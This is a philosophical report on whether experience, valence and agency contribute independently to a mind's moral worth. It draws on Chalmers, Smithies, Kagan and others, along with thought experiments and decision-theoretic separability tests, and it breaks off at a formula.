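# Whether the Components of a Mind's Moral Worth Can Be Valued Independently

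## What does it mean for the moral value of a mind to have several components?

Most people think that a human being or a dog matters morally in a way that a cup does not. Philosophers usually explain the difference by pointing to minds. Humans and dogs have experiences, feel pleasure and pain, and pursue goals. Some philosophers hold that a single feature gives a mind its moral value. The best-known view of this kind is sentientism, on which that feature is the capacity for feeling. Others hold that several features count, such as experience and the pursuit of goals. This leaves open whether each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever the rest of the mind is like, or whether its contribution depends on the other features.

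### Mattering, mattering more, and faring well

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, illustrates this by contrasting a person with a painting. We may have a duty not to destroy either, but the duty not to destroy the painting is for the sake of the people who own or enjoy it, while the duty not to destroy the person is for that person's own sake.

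How much a being matters is a separate question from whether it matters at all. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan agrees with his opponents, whom he calls unitarians, that animals count, but disagrees with them about how much. Unitarians give similar interests equal weight, whether a person or an animal has them. Kagan thinks that people count for more, because the features that make a being count come in degrees and people have more of them, or have them in more developed forms.

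Authors use different terms. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's book, explains that Kagan uses "standing" for counting at all and "status" for counting in a particular way or to a particular degree. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, treats the two words as synonyms and refers instead to full and partial moral status. In this report, "moral status" means mattering at all, and a mind's "moral worth" is how much it matters for its own sake.

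Welfare, by contrast, is how well or badly things go for a being. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) distinguishes welfare subjects (the beings that can be better or worse off), welfare levels (how well they are doing) and welfare goods (whatever makes them intrinsically better off). A miserable person has a lower welfare level than a cheerful one, but hardly anyone would infer that the miserable person matters less.

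Confusing welfare with worth leads to mistakes about animals in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a choice between saving an ordinary adult human and saving a rabbit. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, for different reasons, that death is very bad for the human and not very bad for most animals. On their views, the reason to save the human is much stronger because the human has more to lose, and this is no evidence that the human has greater worth.

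Finally, intrinsic value is the value that a thing has in itself, apart from its effects and relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by asking why it is good to help people in need. The first answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, and this in turn may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the chain of answers has to reach something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else. Intrinsic value in this moral sense can differ from welfare. If John is a villain, his good health may be good for him, but one could deny that it is intrinsically good that he is healthy. Some authors use the term more loosely. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, uses it for any value that is not merely instrumental, even if it depends on a thing's relations to other things.

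### Experience, valence and agency

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it when there is something it is like to be that being. Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, which a mental state has when it influences information processing across many parts of the mind, whether or not the state is felt. Here, "experience" and "consciousness" mean the phenomenal kind unless qualified.

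Chalmers lists four kinds of experience. Sensory consciousness includes seeing and hearing. Affective consciousness includes pleasure, pain, happiness and sorrow. Cognitive consciousness is, roughly, the experience of thinking, and agentive consciousness is the experience of acting. One moment can contain all four, as when someone reads a letter, follows its argument, feels hurt by it and crumples it up.

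Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of a state. Pleasure and pain are the standard examples, and the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* adds nausea and experiences of the sublime. Experiences need not have valence. Chalmers observes that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that in standard scientific models affect can be positive, negative or neutral.

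The word "sentience" often causes confusion because writers use it in different senses. Some mean consciousness in general, others mean affective consciousness, and a few mean only responsiveness to stimuli. In the research agenda, it means the capacity for experiences with valence, which is the sense used here.

Agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, defines it similarly, as the capacity for intentional action. Agency differs from agentive consciousness because a being could conceivably pursue goals without any experience of doing so. For that reason, many philosophers treat agency as a possible source of moral status. Kagan, for example, holds that sentience and agency are each sufficient for moral status.

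### What people mean when they call consciousness valuable

Because there are different kinds of experience, the sentence "consciousness is valuable" can be read in two ways. Kriegel distinguishes a generic reading, which concerns the value of phenomenal consciousness as such, from a specific reading, which concerns the value of some particular kinds of it. He illustrates the difference by supposing that fish and birds have value and that amphibians, reptiles and mammals have none. Animals would then have value in the sense that some kinds of animal do, but nothing would have value just by being an animal.

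Two people can therefore agree that consciousness is valuable while valuing different things. One values being conscious, whatever the experience is like. The other values only pleasant experiences, and calls consciousness valuable because it includes them. They will agree about most ordinary lives, which contain plenty of both consciousness and pleasure. They will disagree about a creature that sees an occasional patch of brightness and feels neither pleased nor displeased by it, because only the first person thinks that creature's experience has any value.

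Philosophers defend both positions. Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, calls them the positive view, on which consciousness itself has intrinsic value regardless of the kind of experience, and the neutral view, on which it is neither good nor bad in itself. Lee favours the neutral view, which is compatible with counting pleasures as good. In Kriegel's terms, Lee answers no to the generic question and yes to the specific one. Lee also quotes Jonathan Glover's suspicion that bare consciousness seems valuable only as long as nobody distinguishes it from higher levels of consciousness.

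Kriegel offers a thought experiment in favour of valuing consciousness as such. A philosophical zombie is a being as much like a conscious human as possible but with no experience. You must choose between a medical procedure that will permanently turn you into a zombie overnight and a life that from now on contains considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure and satisfaction. Kriegel thinks most people would choose the unpleasant life, at least if the pain were not overwhelming, and he infers that people value being conscious apart from how pleasant it is.

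The choice counts against valuing pleasure alone. It is weaker support for the generic reading, because the person who goes on living unpleasantly also keeps conscious thought, curiosity and affection. Someone who valued those particular kinds of experience, but not bare consciousness, would make the same choice. The thought experiment also concerns the welfare of the person choosing, and a conclusion about how much a conscious being matters requires a further step.

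### Two claims about the components

A component of moral worth is a feature of a mind, such as experience, valence or agency, that bears on how much the mind matters. Plurality is the claim that moral worth has several components. Independence is the claim that we can value each component separately, then work out a mind's worth from how much of each it has. In a stricter version of independence, worth is additive, meaning that it is the sum of the components' values, while in a looser version it is only separable, meaning that the ranking of one component's levels never depends on the other components.

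Even if a mind's moral value has several components, it does not follow that each contributes independently of the others. Kriegel's account of what it is to be valuable "in virtue of" something helps to explain why. A feature may be the whole ground of a value or only part of it, just as belief is only part of what makes a person's mental state knowledge. A belief does not contribute a fixed amount of knowledge regardless of whether it is true.

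The valence and duration of an experience are a plainer example. Both affect how good or bad the experience is, but lasting longer makes a pleasant experience better and a painful one worse. So we can't say what an extra hour is worth without knowing what it feels like.

Health economists use a formula of this shape. They measure periods of life in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying the number of years *t* by a weight *v(q)* for the state of health *q* in which a person spends them:

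*u(q, t) = v(q) × t*

On the usual scale, full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) gives weights from a Spanish version. Moderate anxiety with no other problem has a weight of 0.91. The worst state in the classification, with extreme pain, extreme anxiety and confinement to bed, has a weight of −0.65, so it is rated worse than death. Ten more years therefore add 9.1 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in the mild state and subtract 6.5 in the worst one.

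The product cannot be replaced with a sum that gives one score *a(q)* to the state of health and another score *b(t)* to its duration. Since *b* takes no account of the state of health, the ten extra years would have to both raise it by 9.1 and lower it by 6.5. When Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues describe quality and quantity of life in this model as mutually independent, they mean that the weight of a health state stays the same however long the state lasts. Each state's weight can stay constant over time even if an extra year has positive value in one state and negative value in another.

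Even the formula does not match people's actual preferences. The same researchers asked 90 economics students to compare periods of 0 to 57 years in seven states of health. When the students chose between pairs of options, 43 of them wanted more years up to a point and fewer beyond it for at least one state. When they ranked the options, 64 did. For many of these students, then, the value of another year depended on both the state of health and how many years they would already have spent in it. These are students' answers about imaginary illnesses, and they concern only welfare.

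Addition has a place in this area, as when Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, adds up the values of whole pleasures and pains. He lists intensity and duration among the circumstances that make a pleasure or a pain greater or smaller in value, then sums the values of all the pleasures on one side and of all the pains on the other. Duration has already helped fix each value before he sums them, so he does not give separate points for length and pleasantness.

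A defender of independence could reply that duration is not a component, only a measure of how much pleasure or pain there is. This seems fair, but the defender then concedes that a feature can make a large difference to value without having any value of its own. The defender therefore needs an argument that experience or agency is not such a feature.

Theories of moral status offer an example closer to minds. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a threshold conception, a feature sufficient for a certain degree of status gives a being exactly that degree, and other features sufficient for the same or a lower degree add nothing. Suppose experience and agency were each sufficient for the highest degree. Agency would then give that degree to a mind without experience, but add nothing to the status of a mind that already had experience. Both features would be grounds of worth,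 so plurality would hold, but independence would fail.

The rival scalar conception allows a second feature to raise a being's status. In the encyclopedia's example, the capacity for preferences gives a certain status, the capacity for consciousness gives a lesser one, and the two together give slightly more than preferences alone. This fits better with independence but does not establish it, because the increase might be smaller than the status consciousness would give by itself.

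### Four minds

Testing independence takes minds that have the components in different combinations. With two features, experience and goals, there are four.

| Mind | Experience | Goals | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | It takes in and stores information, but feels nothing and aims at nothing. |
| Experience only | Yes | No | It has sensations, perhaps pleasant or painful ones, but wants nothing and sets out to do nothing. |
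| Goals only | No | Yes | It makes plans and acts on them, and there is nothing it is like to be it. |
| Both | Yes | Yes | It has experiences and pursues goals, as an ordinary human being does. |

The mind with neither feature is barely a mind, and serves as a baseline.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) imagines individuals who come close to the experience-only mind. They feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or intentions. He uses them to support the claim that how strong a reason we have to prevent suffering depends on the moral status of the one who suffers. If he is right, the same pain can count for more in one mind than in another, which is a problem for assigning pain a single value.

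A simpler example, which Chalmers takes from Declan Smithies, is a blob on the ocean floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness. Smithies thinks the blob clearly lacks moral status. Chalmers leans towards granting it some, without much confidence. Lee's 2025 account adds a third possibility, that the blob is a welfare subject whose life could not go better or worse. The account counts every being with the capacity for consciousness as a welfare subject, even one whose welfare level could only ever be zero.

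The goals-only mind need not resemble a human being, although the philosophical zombie is its most familiar form. Kriegel (2022), in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, reports a strong intuition that a zombie's life is never good or bad for the zombie, and finds considerable costs in every explanation of it and in rejecting it. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues the other way: beings without sentience are conceivable whose lives could still go well or badly, and such beings would have some moral status. (Delon calls such lives "sites of valence", a wider use of the word than the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state.)

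The table has no column for valence, and the mind with both features may or may not have it. Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, who consciously perceive, think and act, and may want to advance science or help those around them, but never feel pleasure or pain. Adding valence as a third feature would give the table six rows rather than eight, since nothing can have a pleasant or painful experience without having an experience.

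Some philosophers argue that not all of these combinations are possible. Wilcox argues that any mind with the capacities required for sentience also has agency, and that any mind with the capacities required for agency is also sentient. If so, the goals-only mind is impossible, and the only possible experience-only minds are those like the blob, whose experiences have no valence. Chalmers points to contrary evidence from neuroscientists, who distinguish wanting (motivation) from liking (affect) and argue that each can occur without the other.

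Whether two features can occur separately is a different question from whether they can be valued separately. A restaurant that never serves the meal without the wine can still price each one on its own. Conversely, an hour can be pleasant or painful, but the hour has no value by itself.

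## Can a single property explain why a mind matters?

A single-property view of moral status holds that one property is both necessary and sufficient for a being to matter for its own sake. The main candidates are valence, experience of any kind, conscious motivation and agency. Philosophers test whether a property is necessary by imagining a mind that lacks it but has much else, and whether it is sufficient by imagining a mind that has it and almost nothing else.

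### Four candidates

Affective sentientism is the view that a being has moral status if and only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Bentham thought the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, finds the same idea in Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, where Singer calls the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others".

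*Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia, 2022) argues that a being must be sentient to have moral status. If a being has moral status, we can have obligations for its sake, so it must have interests. A car needs oil to run and the moon needs to avoid obliteration to go on existing, but neither has interests, because neither can care what happens to it. Caring requires the capacity to find things pleasant or unpleasant. DeGrazia understands these words broadly, so a robot with no bodily sensations would be sentient if it felt frustrated at getting a child to school late.

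Chalmers prefers consciousness sentientism, the view that a being has moral status if and only if it can have some kind of experience. He is sympathetic to this view but does not find it obviously correct. He thinks affective sentientism, by contrast, is almost obviously false.

Luke Roelofs defends a position between these two, motivational sentientism, with three premises:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
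2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness.

Roelofs concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. These states include feelings and dispassionate judgments that something is worth doing. Strictly, the premises support only the claim that this capacity is necessary for moral status. The claim that it is sufficient also requires the assumption that a conscious motive is enough to give a being interests.

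The fourth candidate is agency. Delon thinks a being without sentience can have a life that goes well or badly, because events can promote or frustrate its aims or involve the exercise of its agency, as planning and exploring do. He thinks sentient beings also matter, whether or not they are agents, so his view relies on two properties. Wilcox holds the single-property view that agency is both necessary and sufficient for a being to matter.

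These views disagree about four imaginary minds: the zombie, the Vulcan, the blob that experiences only brightness, and what Chalmers calls a pure thinker. A pure thinker has rich conscious thoughts, perhaps about mathematics, but no sensations, feelings or motivation to act.

| Does it have moral status? | Zombie | Vulcan | Pure thinker | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective sentientism | No | No | No | No |
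| Motivational sentientism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Consciousness sentientism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency view | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table assumes that all four minds are possible, that zombies and Vulcans have goals, and that merely thinking is not a way of acting. Philosophers dispute each of these assumptions.

### The appeal of a single explanation

We seem to recognise the value of valenced experience just by having it. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, observes that pain immediately strikes us as bad and is hard to conceive of otherwise. (Dung uses "sentience" for the capacity for experience in general.) Comparing cases supports the same conclusion, since surgery is less bad for an anaesthetised patient than for one who feels it, apart from any lasting damage. The pains of masochists may be exceptions, as may those of people with pain asymbolia,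 who feel pain without finding it unpleasant, but these cases hardly cast doubt on the badness of ordinary suffering.

This is good evidence that some experiences matter, but it is no evidence that only experiences do. Dung distinguishes strong sentientism, which holds that only consciousness is morally relevant, from weak sentientism, which allows for other morally relevant properties. He defends only the weak version.

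An argument for necessity has to come from elsewhere. The most influential one starts from Peter Railton's resonance constraint. Railton held that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with something the person would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. He wrote that denying this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The constraint is compatible with many theories of welfare. For example, friendship could be an objective good, as long as nobody can have a friend while being wholly indifferent to the friendship.

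Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, uses the constraint to argue for affective sentientism. He argues that a being is a welfare subject only if it has desires or other favourable attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act, and that these attitudes give it such reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it favours. A being that cannot feel pleasure therefore has no welfare. Smithies also assumes that only welfare subjects have moral status, so he concludes that such a being has no moral status either.

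The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Smithies supports it with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he takes no pleasure in the radio being on. Quinn and Smithies agree that this disposition gives Radioman no reason to turn on a radio. Quinn thought Radioman lacked a belief that turning it on would lead to something good. Smithies answers that an unjustified belief cannot justify an action, and that a justified one only passes on the justification of whatever supports it. He holds that pleasure in something for its own sake ends this regress.

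Chalmers replies that the same regress threatens beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have familiar ways of stopping it, such as appealing to intuition or to beliefs that need no further support. He also thinks Radioman is a poor model for a Vulcan, which acts because it judges its ends important. This second point seems right, because Radioman lacks both pleasure and any judgment that radios are worth turning on, so we cannot tell from his case which of the two he needs.

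Another attraction of Smithies's argument is that it explains why zombies would lack moral status. If pleasure were the only welfare good, the explanation would be easy. But like many philosophers, Smithies thinks that two people with identical experiences can differ in welfare if only one of them is deceived about the world. If friendship and achievement are good in themselves, it is puzzling that a zombie could not have them. On Smithies's account, nothing can be good for a zombie because nothing can resonate with it. He points out that Vulcans would lack moral status for the same reason. Chalmers suggests instead that consciousness enables other things to have value for a being, which would allow Vulcans to have moral status.

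Other sentientists explain the connection between experience and moral status differently. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) argues that sentience confers status because it confers a level of welfare. It rejects the views that experience confers status by being valuable to the one who has it or by conferring a capacity for welfare.

### Minds without pleasure or pain

Chalmers tests affective sentientism with a runaway trolley that will hit either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. He judges that we should not kill the Vulcans to save the human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. In his view, a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. If we had to choose between one human and one Vulcan, the joy or suffering in the human's future might decide the choice, but that would be a difference in the welfare at stake. Chalmers also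 argues that humans with very faint feelings do not seem to matter less than anyone else.

Smithies finds these judgments intuitively compelling but suspects that people often imagine the wrong creature, such as one that is merely numb. An injured motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic can still be pleased to have survived, but a Vulcan cannot be pleased about anything and feels no desire or emotion. Actual people are an unreliable guide to what a Vulcan would be like. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness, comes close to fitting half of the description, but Chalmers notes that she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

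Smithies also objects that Vulcans might matter only because of their effects on others, as a painting does. Destroying a rainforest for a quicker commute would be monstrous, even though a rainforest has no moral status. Chalmers replies that even if we stipulate that a Vulcan's death would affect nobody else, killing it would still be about as bad as killing a human. This answers the objection as Smithies puts it, since a forest whose loss affected nobody would have no derived significance. But the two philosophers still disagree about the stipulated case.

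Another objection is that Vulcans are impossible because every conscious state involves some affect. Smithies doesn't press it, since he agrees with Chalmers that some experiences have no valence, but he denies that Vulcans have desires. Chalmers replies with a distinction he credits to Melinda Vadas. Some desires depend on feeling, like wanting a good meal because one will enjoy it, and others depend on a judgment of value, like wanting to advance science because one thinks it important. Vulcans would have only the second kind, which Chalmers considers about as morally significant as the first. If caring involves feeling by definition, as someone might insist, Vulcans would care about nothing, but they would still value things and live accordingly.

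DeGrazia discusses a similar case, which he credits to Frances Kamm, of angels who are conscious but have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and who prefer to act in accordance with the moral law. Interfering with them seems to thwart an interest of theirs. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care about their aims, they will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, so they are sentient after all, and that if they feel nothing, they are invulnerable and have no interests. He thinks that much of the point of ascribing moral status is to recognise that a being is vulnerable, and that even a perfect, omnipotent God would lack moral status because he would be invulnerable.

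But an angel is not invulnerable in the way an omnipotent God is, because other people can make its projects fail. DeGrazia must therefore mean that failure cannot hurt an angel that feels nothing, which is close to the point in dispute. He holds his position tentatively and offers unpersuaded readers a "friendly amendment": to have moral status, a being must be conscious and either be sentient or have values.

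DeGrazia is firmer about a simpler mind. His paper *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status* (2020) describes a robot that has perceptions, thoughts and memories and does what its makers built it to do, but cares about nothing, including its own destruction. He suggests that we might admire it as we admire a rainbow, but could not sympathise with it. Unlike the angels, the robot has no values of its own, so a person could agree with DeGrazia about the robot and still think that the angels matter.

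Some support for the moral status of Vulcans comes from philosophers who think experience is essential. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) consider a creature that consciously longs for the world to be a certain way, but whose longing is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They think this experience would give the creature moral status.

### Experience with little else

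The opposite test for consciousness sentientism is a mind that has experience and almost nothing else. Lee compares two worlds, each containing a single creature. One creature has an experience of slight brightness and no other mental life, and the other is not conscious at all. Lee judges the first world to be no more valuable than the second.

The blob in Smithies's paper has a richer mind than the one Chalmers describes. It cannot move, but it has perceptions and simple thoughts, such as that something is red. It is indifferent to red things and to its own continued existence. We could not benefit it by bringing red things closer or harm it by taking them away, so Smithies concludes that it has no welfare. Chalmers's doubts are only about the simpler blob. He thinks a blob capable of conscious thought has moral status, perhaps full moral status.

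In a similar example, Kagan imagines a being that experiences the colour blue but has no pleasure, pain or preferences, and he hesitates to grant it moral status. Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that nothing could raise or lower this being's welfare, so nobody could harm it even if it had moral status. That would explain Kagan's hesitation while still allowing that experience is enough for moral status. It would also mean that the being's status makes no practical difference, at least where harm and benefit are concerned.

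Smithies adapts another argument from Lee, about a creature whose only experience is a mild pain. If being conscious were always good for the one who is conscious, its value would outweigh a mild enough pain, and the creature would be better off overall than if it felt nothing. Smithies finds this implausible. He allows that a world containing consciousness may be better in some respect than a world without it, just as a world with unconscious life may be better than one of rocks and dust, but he thinks this doesn't benefit the creature. The argument assumes that the value of being conscious stays the same as the pain varies, and someone who thinks consciousness is always good for its subject could reject that assumption.

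Chalmers replies by questioning the resonance constraint. He thinks consciousness can be good for a being with no attitude towards it. He also suspects that, even if the constraint is true, a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive. Railton's wording allows this, since it refers to what someone would find attractive if rational and aware. But a blob capable of reflecting on its experience would have a very different mind from the actual blob's, and its preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for a creature that only sees brightness.

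Chalmers uses pure thinkers as a counterexample to motivational sentientism. He models them on Avicenna's flying man, a thought experiment about a person with no sensory input, and on Descartes's idea of a pure intellect. He thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human. A motivational sentientist can reply that thinking about mathematics is a mental action that the thinker presumably wants to perform, so the thinker has conscious motivation. The counterexample avoids this reply only if the thinker has a brute disposition to think, without any desire to do so, and Chalmers is not sure that such a being is possible. He rejects motivational sentientism but considers it much more tenable than affective sentientism.

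Smithies has a more down-to-earth counterexample, based on David Lewis's imagined madman, whose pain gives him no motivation to relieve it. The pain is surely still bad for him. A being with only pains like this would suffer without being motivated, and most people would want to help it.

### Goals without experience

Chalmers uses trolley choices to test whether zombies matter, setting aside any use they might be to others. If we can save either one human or one zombie, he judges strongly that we should save the human, which suggests that consciousness counts for something. He still favours the human over five zombies, though less strongly, and Smithies agrees. Zombies could still have some moral status on this verdict. If we may add up lives, it implies only that each zombie matters less than a fifth as much as a human.

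The third choice is between saving one conscious chicken and saving a planet of zombies. Someone who would save the chicken presumably thinks that zombies have no moral status. Chalmers finds his intuitions unclear, but in practice he would kill the chicken, mainly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken, saving a thousand zombies would be worth killing one chicken, and a planet could hold billions. So his choice is not evidence that zombies matter. Smithies explains the reluctance to destroy the planet differently. He suggests that zombies might be important to conscious beings, as rainforests are.

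In Kagan's example, a scientist from Earth has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open to see how it works. The robot's mother rushes up and begs the scientist to let her child go. The robots are not sentient, but they have plans, desires and hopes for the future. Kagan has no doubt that dissecting the child would be wrong. Kriegel, by contrast, thinks only a seriously confused person could believe that rearranging metal plates harms anyone. He complains that emotional words like "desperately" and "angry" lead readers to imagine feelings the robots do not have.

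Commenters on *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also disagreed about the case. One leaned strongly towards dissecting the child, given an assurance that the robots had no experiences. Another found the assurance hard to take seriously and wondered how such robots could fail to be conscious. A handful of comments is weak evidence of what most people think, but the second reaction is a reason for caution, because anyone who cannot fully believe that the robots lack experience is judging a different case from the one Kagan describes.

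Brouwer and van der Deijl question the notion of agency behind Kagan's verdict. Kagan understands a desire as a disposition to act in ways that, according to one's beliefs, tend to bring about some state of affairs. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that even a thermostat has a rudimentary belief and desire in this sense. Moss, which grows away from the sun, might qualify too. Kagan presumably doesn't want to give either moral status. He could add that agents must care about their goals, but Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that caring in the morally relevant sense is an experience. Agency would then either include too much or be limited to conscious beings.

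Kagan told them that he could require more complex representations and more flexible responses to changing circumstances, a condition that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would meet and a thermostat would not. They doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. Vagueness alone is a weak objection, because consciousness may have unclear boundaries too. Dung accepts that physicalists, who hold that consciousness is physical, must concede some indeterminacy about which beings have it. It is harder for Kagan to explain why greater complexity should make a mere mechanism matter.

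Wilcox would reject the example, since he thinks that every agent is sentient. By contrast, Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without having any experience. This argument makes beings like Kagan's robots easier to take seriously, but it concerns moral agency, and whether such beings would have moral status is a further question.

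### From one property to a list

Chalmers responds to these cases by distinguishing between kinds of consciousness. He is confident that affective consciousness suffices for moral status, and reasonably confident that cognitive and agentive consciousness each suffice. He uses the sufficiency of these last two to explain his verdict on Vulcans. He is less sure about sensory consciousness. If the blob that sees only brightness has no moral status, he would adopt a list on which a being has moral status if it has affective, cognitive or agentive consciousness.

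Chalmers is also somewhat attracted to a second proposal, in which experience of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and cognitive consciousness is necessary and sufficient for full moral status. The blob and an animal that felt pain but had no conscious thoughts would then have partial status, while a Vulcan would have full status. He acknowledges that some animals may well have conscious thoughts, and that he might need further conditions to exclude them from full status.

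Under the first proposal, the capacity for pleasure and pain is one of three ways to acquire moral status. Under the second, it gives a being no more status than any other experience would, so giving a Vulcan feelings could greatly change its welfare without changing its moral status.

A list can fit verdicts that no single property can. Someone who thinks that Vulcans and pure thinkers have moral status, and that zombies and the brightness blob do not, must reject every view in the table. This argument depends on the pure thinker, because motivational sentientism fits the other three verdicts. Anyone who doubts that pure thinkers are possible needs another case to rule out motivational sentientism, such as a being whose pain does not motivate it. A critic might add that motivational sentientism already combines two components, since it counts both feelings and dispassionate judgments of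 value.

The case for several components is therefore only as strong as a particular combination of intuitions, and philosophers who have thought hard about these examples disagree about most of them. Smithies, who rejects the verdict on Vulcans, can also ask what the items on a list have in common and why those items, and not others, should confer moral status. His own view answers that question, but it implies a verdict on Vulcans that Chalmers finds monstrous.

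Chalmers's views on Vulcans and zombies also challenge the idea that each component has a fixed value. For the sake of argument, he allows that a zombie could have desires without feeling, just as a Vulcan does. He has the intuition that these desires are enough to give a conscious creature moral status. He has no such intuition about the zombie, though his views on zombies remain unsettled. If he is right about both, how much a mind's goals contribute to its moral worth depends on whether it also has experience.

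## What would it take to value the components independently?

If Chalmers is right about Vulcans and zombies, independence fails, but it can also fail in milder ways. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, have developed tests for distinguishing these failures. They usually apply these tests to options such as jobs or houses, but the tests concern only how values combine, so they also apply to the components of a mind.

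### Rankings and amounts

Separability, on which the ranking of one component's levels never depends on the others, is what decision analysts call preferential independence. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, defines it formally. Write (*a*, *c*) for level *a* of one component together with level *c* of another, and ≥ for "at least as good as". The first component is separable from the second if, for all levels *a* and *b* of the first and all levels *c* and *d* of the second,

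(*a*, *c*) ≥ (*b*, *c*) if and only if (*a*, *d*) ≥ (*b*, *d*)

If the components can be valued independently, then if having goals makes an unconscious mind better, it must also make a conscious mind better. And if having goals makes no difference to the worth of an unconscious mind, it must make no difference to the worth of a conscious one.

One of Keeling's examples about reasons for action shows a complete failure of separability. A bomb will explode if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in different positions. They are now in the same position, and a villain at each switch plans to flip it at midnight. We ought to panic if only one villain gets past the guards, but we need not if both do. The Chicago villain's success is therefore bad news if the London villain fails and good news if the London villain succeeds.

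Additivity is a stronger requirement, because it requires each component to contribute the same amount whatever the other components are like. If goals make every mind better, but improve a conscious mind far more than an unconscious one, then goals are separable from experience, but the value of the two is not additive.

### Numbers for the four minds

Assigning a moral worth *v* to each of the four minds lets us measure how far a view departs from additivity:

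interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(experience only) − *v*(goals only) + *v*(neither)

The interaction is the amount that goals add to a conscious mind minus the amount they add to an unconscious one. It is also the amount that experience adds to a mind with goals minus the amount it adds to a mind without them. If the interaction is zero, each component adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If it is positive, the components are worth more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and if it is negative, they are worth less.

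The numbers below are invented to illustrate five possible views.

| View | Neither | Experience only | Goals only | Both | Interaction | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Goals count only in a conscious mind | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | Experience is, goals are not |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Neither is |
| Either suffices | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −7 | Neither is |
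| Each counts alone, and more in company | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 | Yes |

When goals count only in a conscious mind, they add nothing to a mind without experience and 3 to a mind with it. Having goals is therefore strictly better than lacking them only if the mind has experience, so goals are not separable from experience. Experience is separable from goals because it improves a mind either way, by 4 without goals and by 7 with them.

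On the both-required view, each component adds value only when the other is present. On the either-suffices view, as on the threshold conception of moral status, each adds value only when the other is absent. Both views therefore imply that having either component is strictly preferred to lacking it in one case and tied with lacking it in the other.

None of the five views resembles the bomb, because adding a component never makes a mind worse. Separability fails on these views only where a component sometimes makes no difference, so a small change in value can restore it and still leave a large interaction. For example, if a goals-only mind were worth 0.1 instead of 0 on the view that goals count only in a conscious mind, goals would become separable, but the interaction would still be 2.9.

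The calculation also requires all four minds to be possible. If Wilcox is right that every agent is sentient, a mind with goals but no experience is impossible, and any values we give the other three minds will fit a sum. For example, if a mind with neither is worth 0, one with only experience is worth 4, and one with both is worth 7, we could credit experience with 4 and goals with 3, and there would be no fourth case to test this against. Valence raises the same problem because it requires experience. Keeling makes a similar point about reasons, arguing that separability may hold only trivially where some combinations cannot occur.

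Judgments about moral status reveal less about how the components combine than judgments about moral worth do, because status is yes-or-no. Suppose experience scores 4, goals score 3, and a mind has moral status if its total reaches some threshold. A mind needs both components if the threshold is 7, but either is enough if it is 3. Someone who thinks only minds with both components have moral status could therefore still believe that the components' scores are simply added together.

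But this freedom comes from choosing the threshold. In the model of reasons that Keeling criticises, the threshold is fixed at zero, and a missing factor counts against an action as much as its presence would count for it. He proves that such a model can represent cases where both of two reasons are needed, or cases where either is enough, but not both kinds. Letting the threshold vary would solve the problem, but something other than the weights of the reasons would then have to explain why it varies.

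### When does a ranking fit a sum?

People often have a clearer idea of which minds matter more than of how much more they matter. So we can ask when a ranking of all the possible combinations fits a sum of scores, one for each component:

*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

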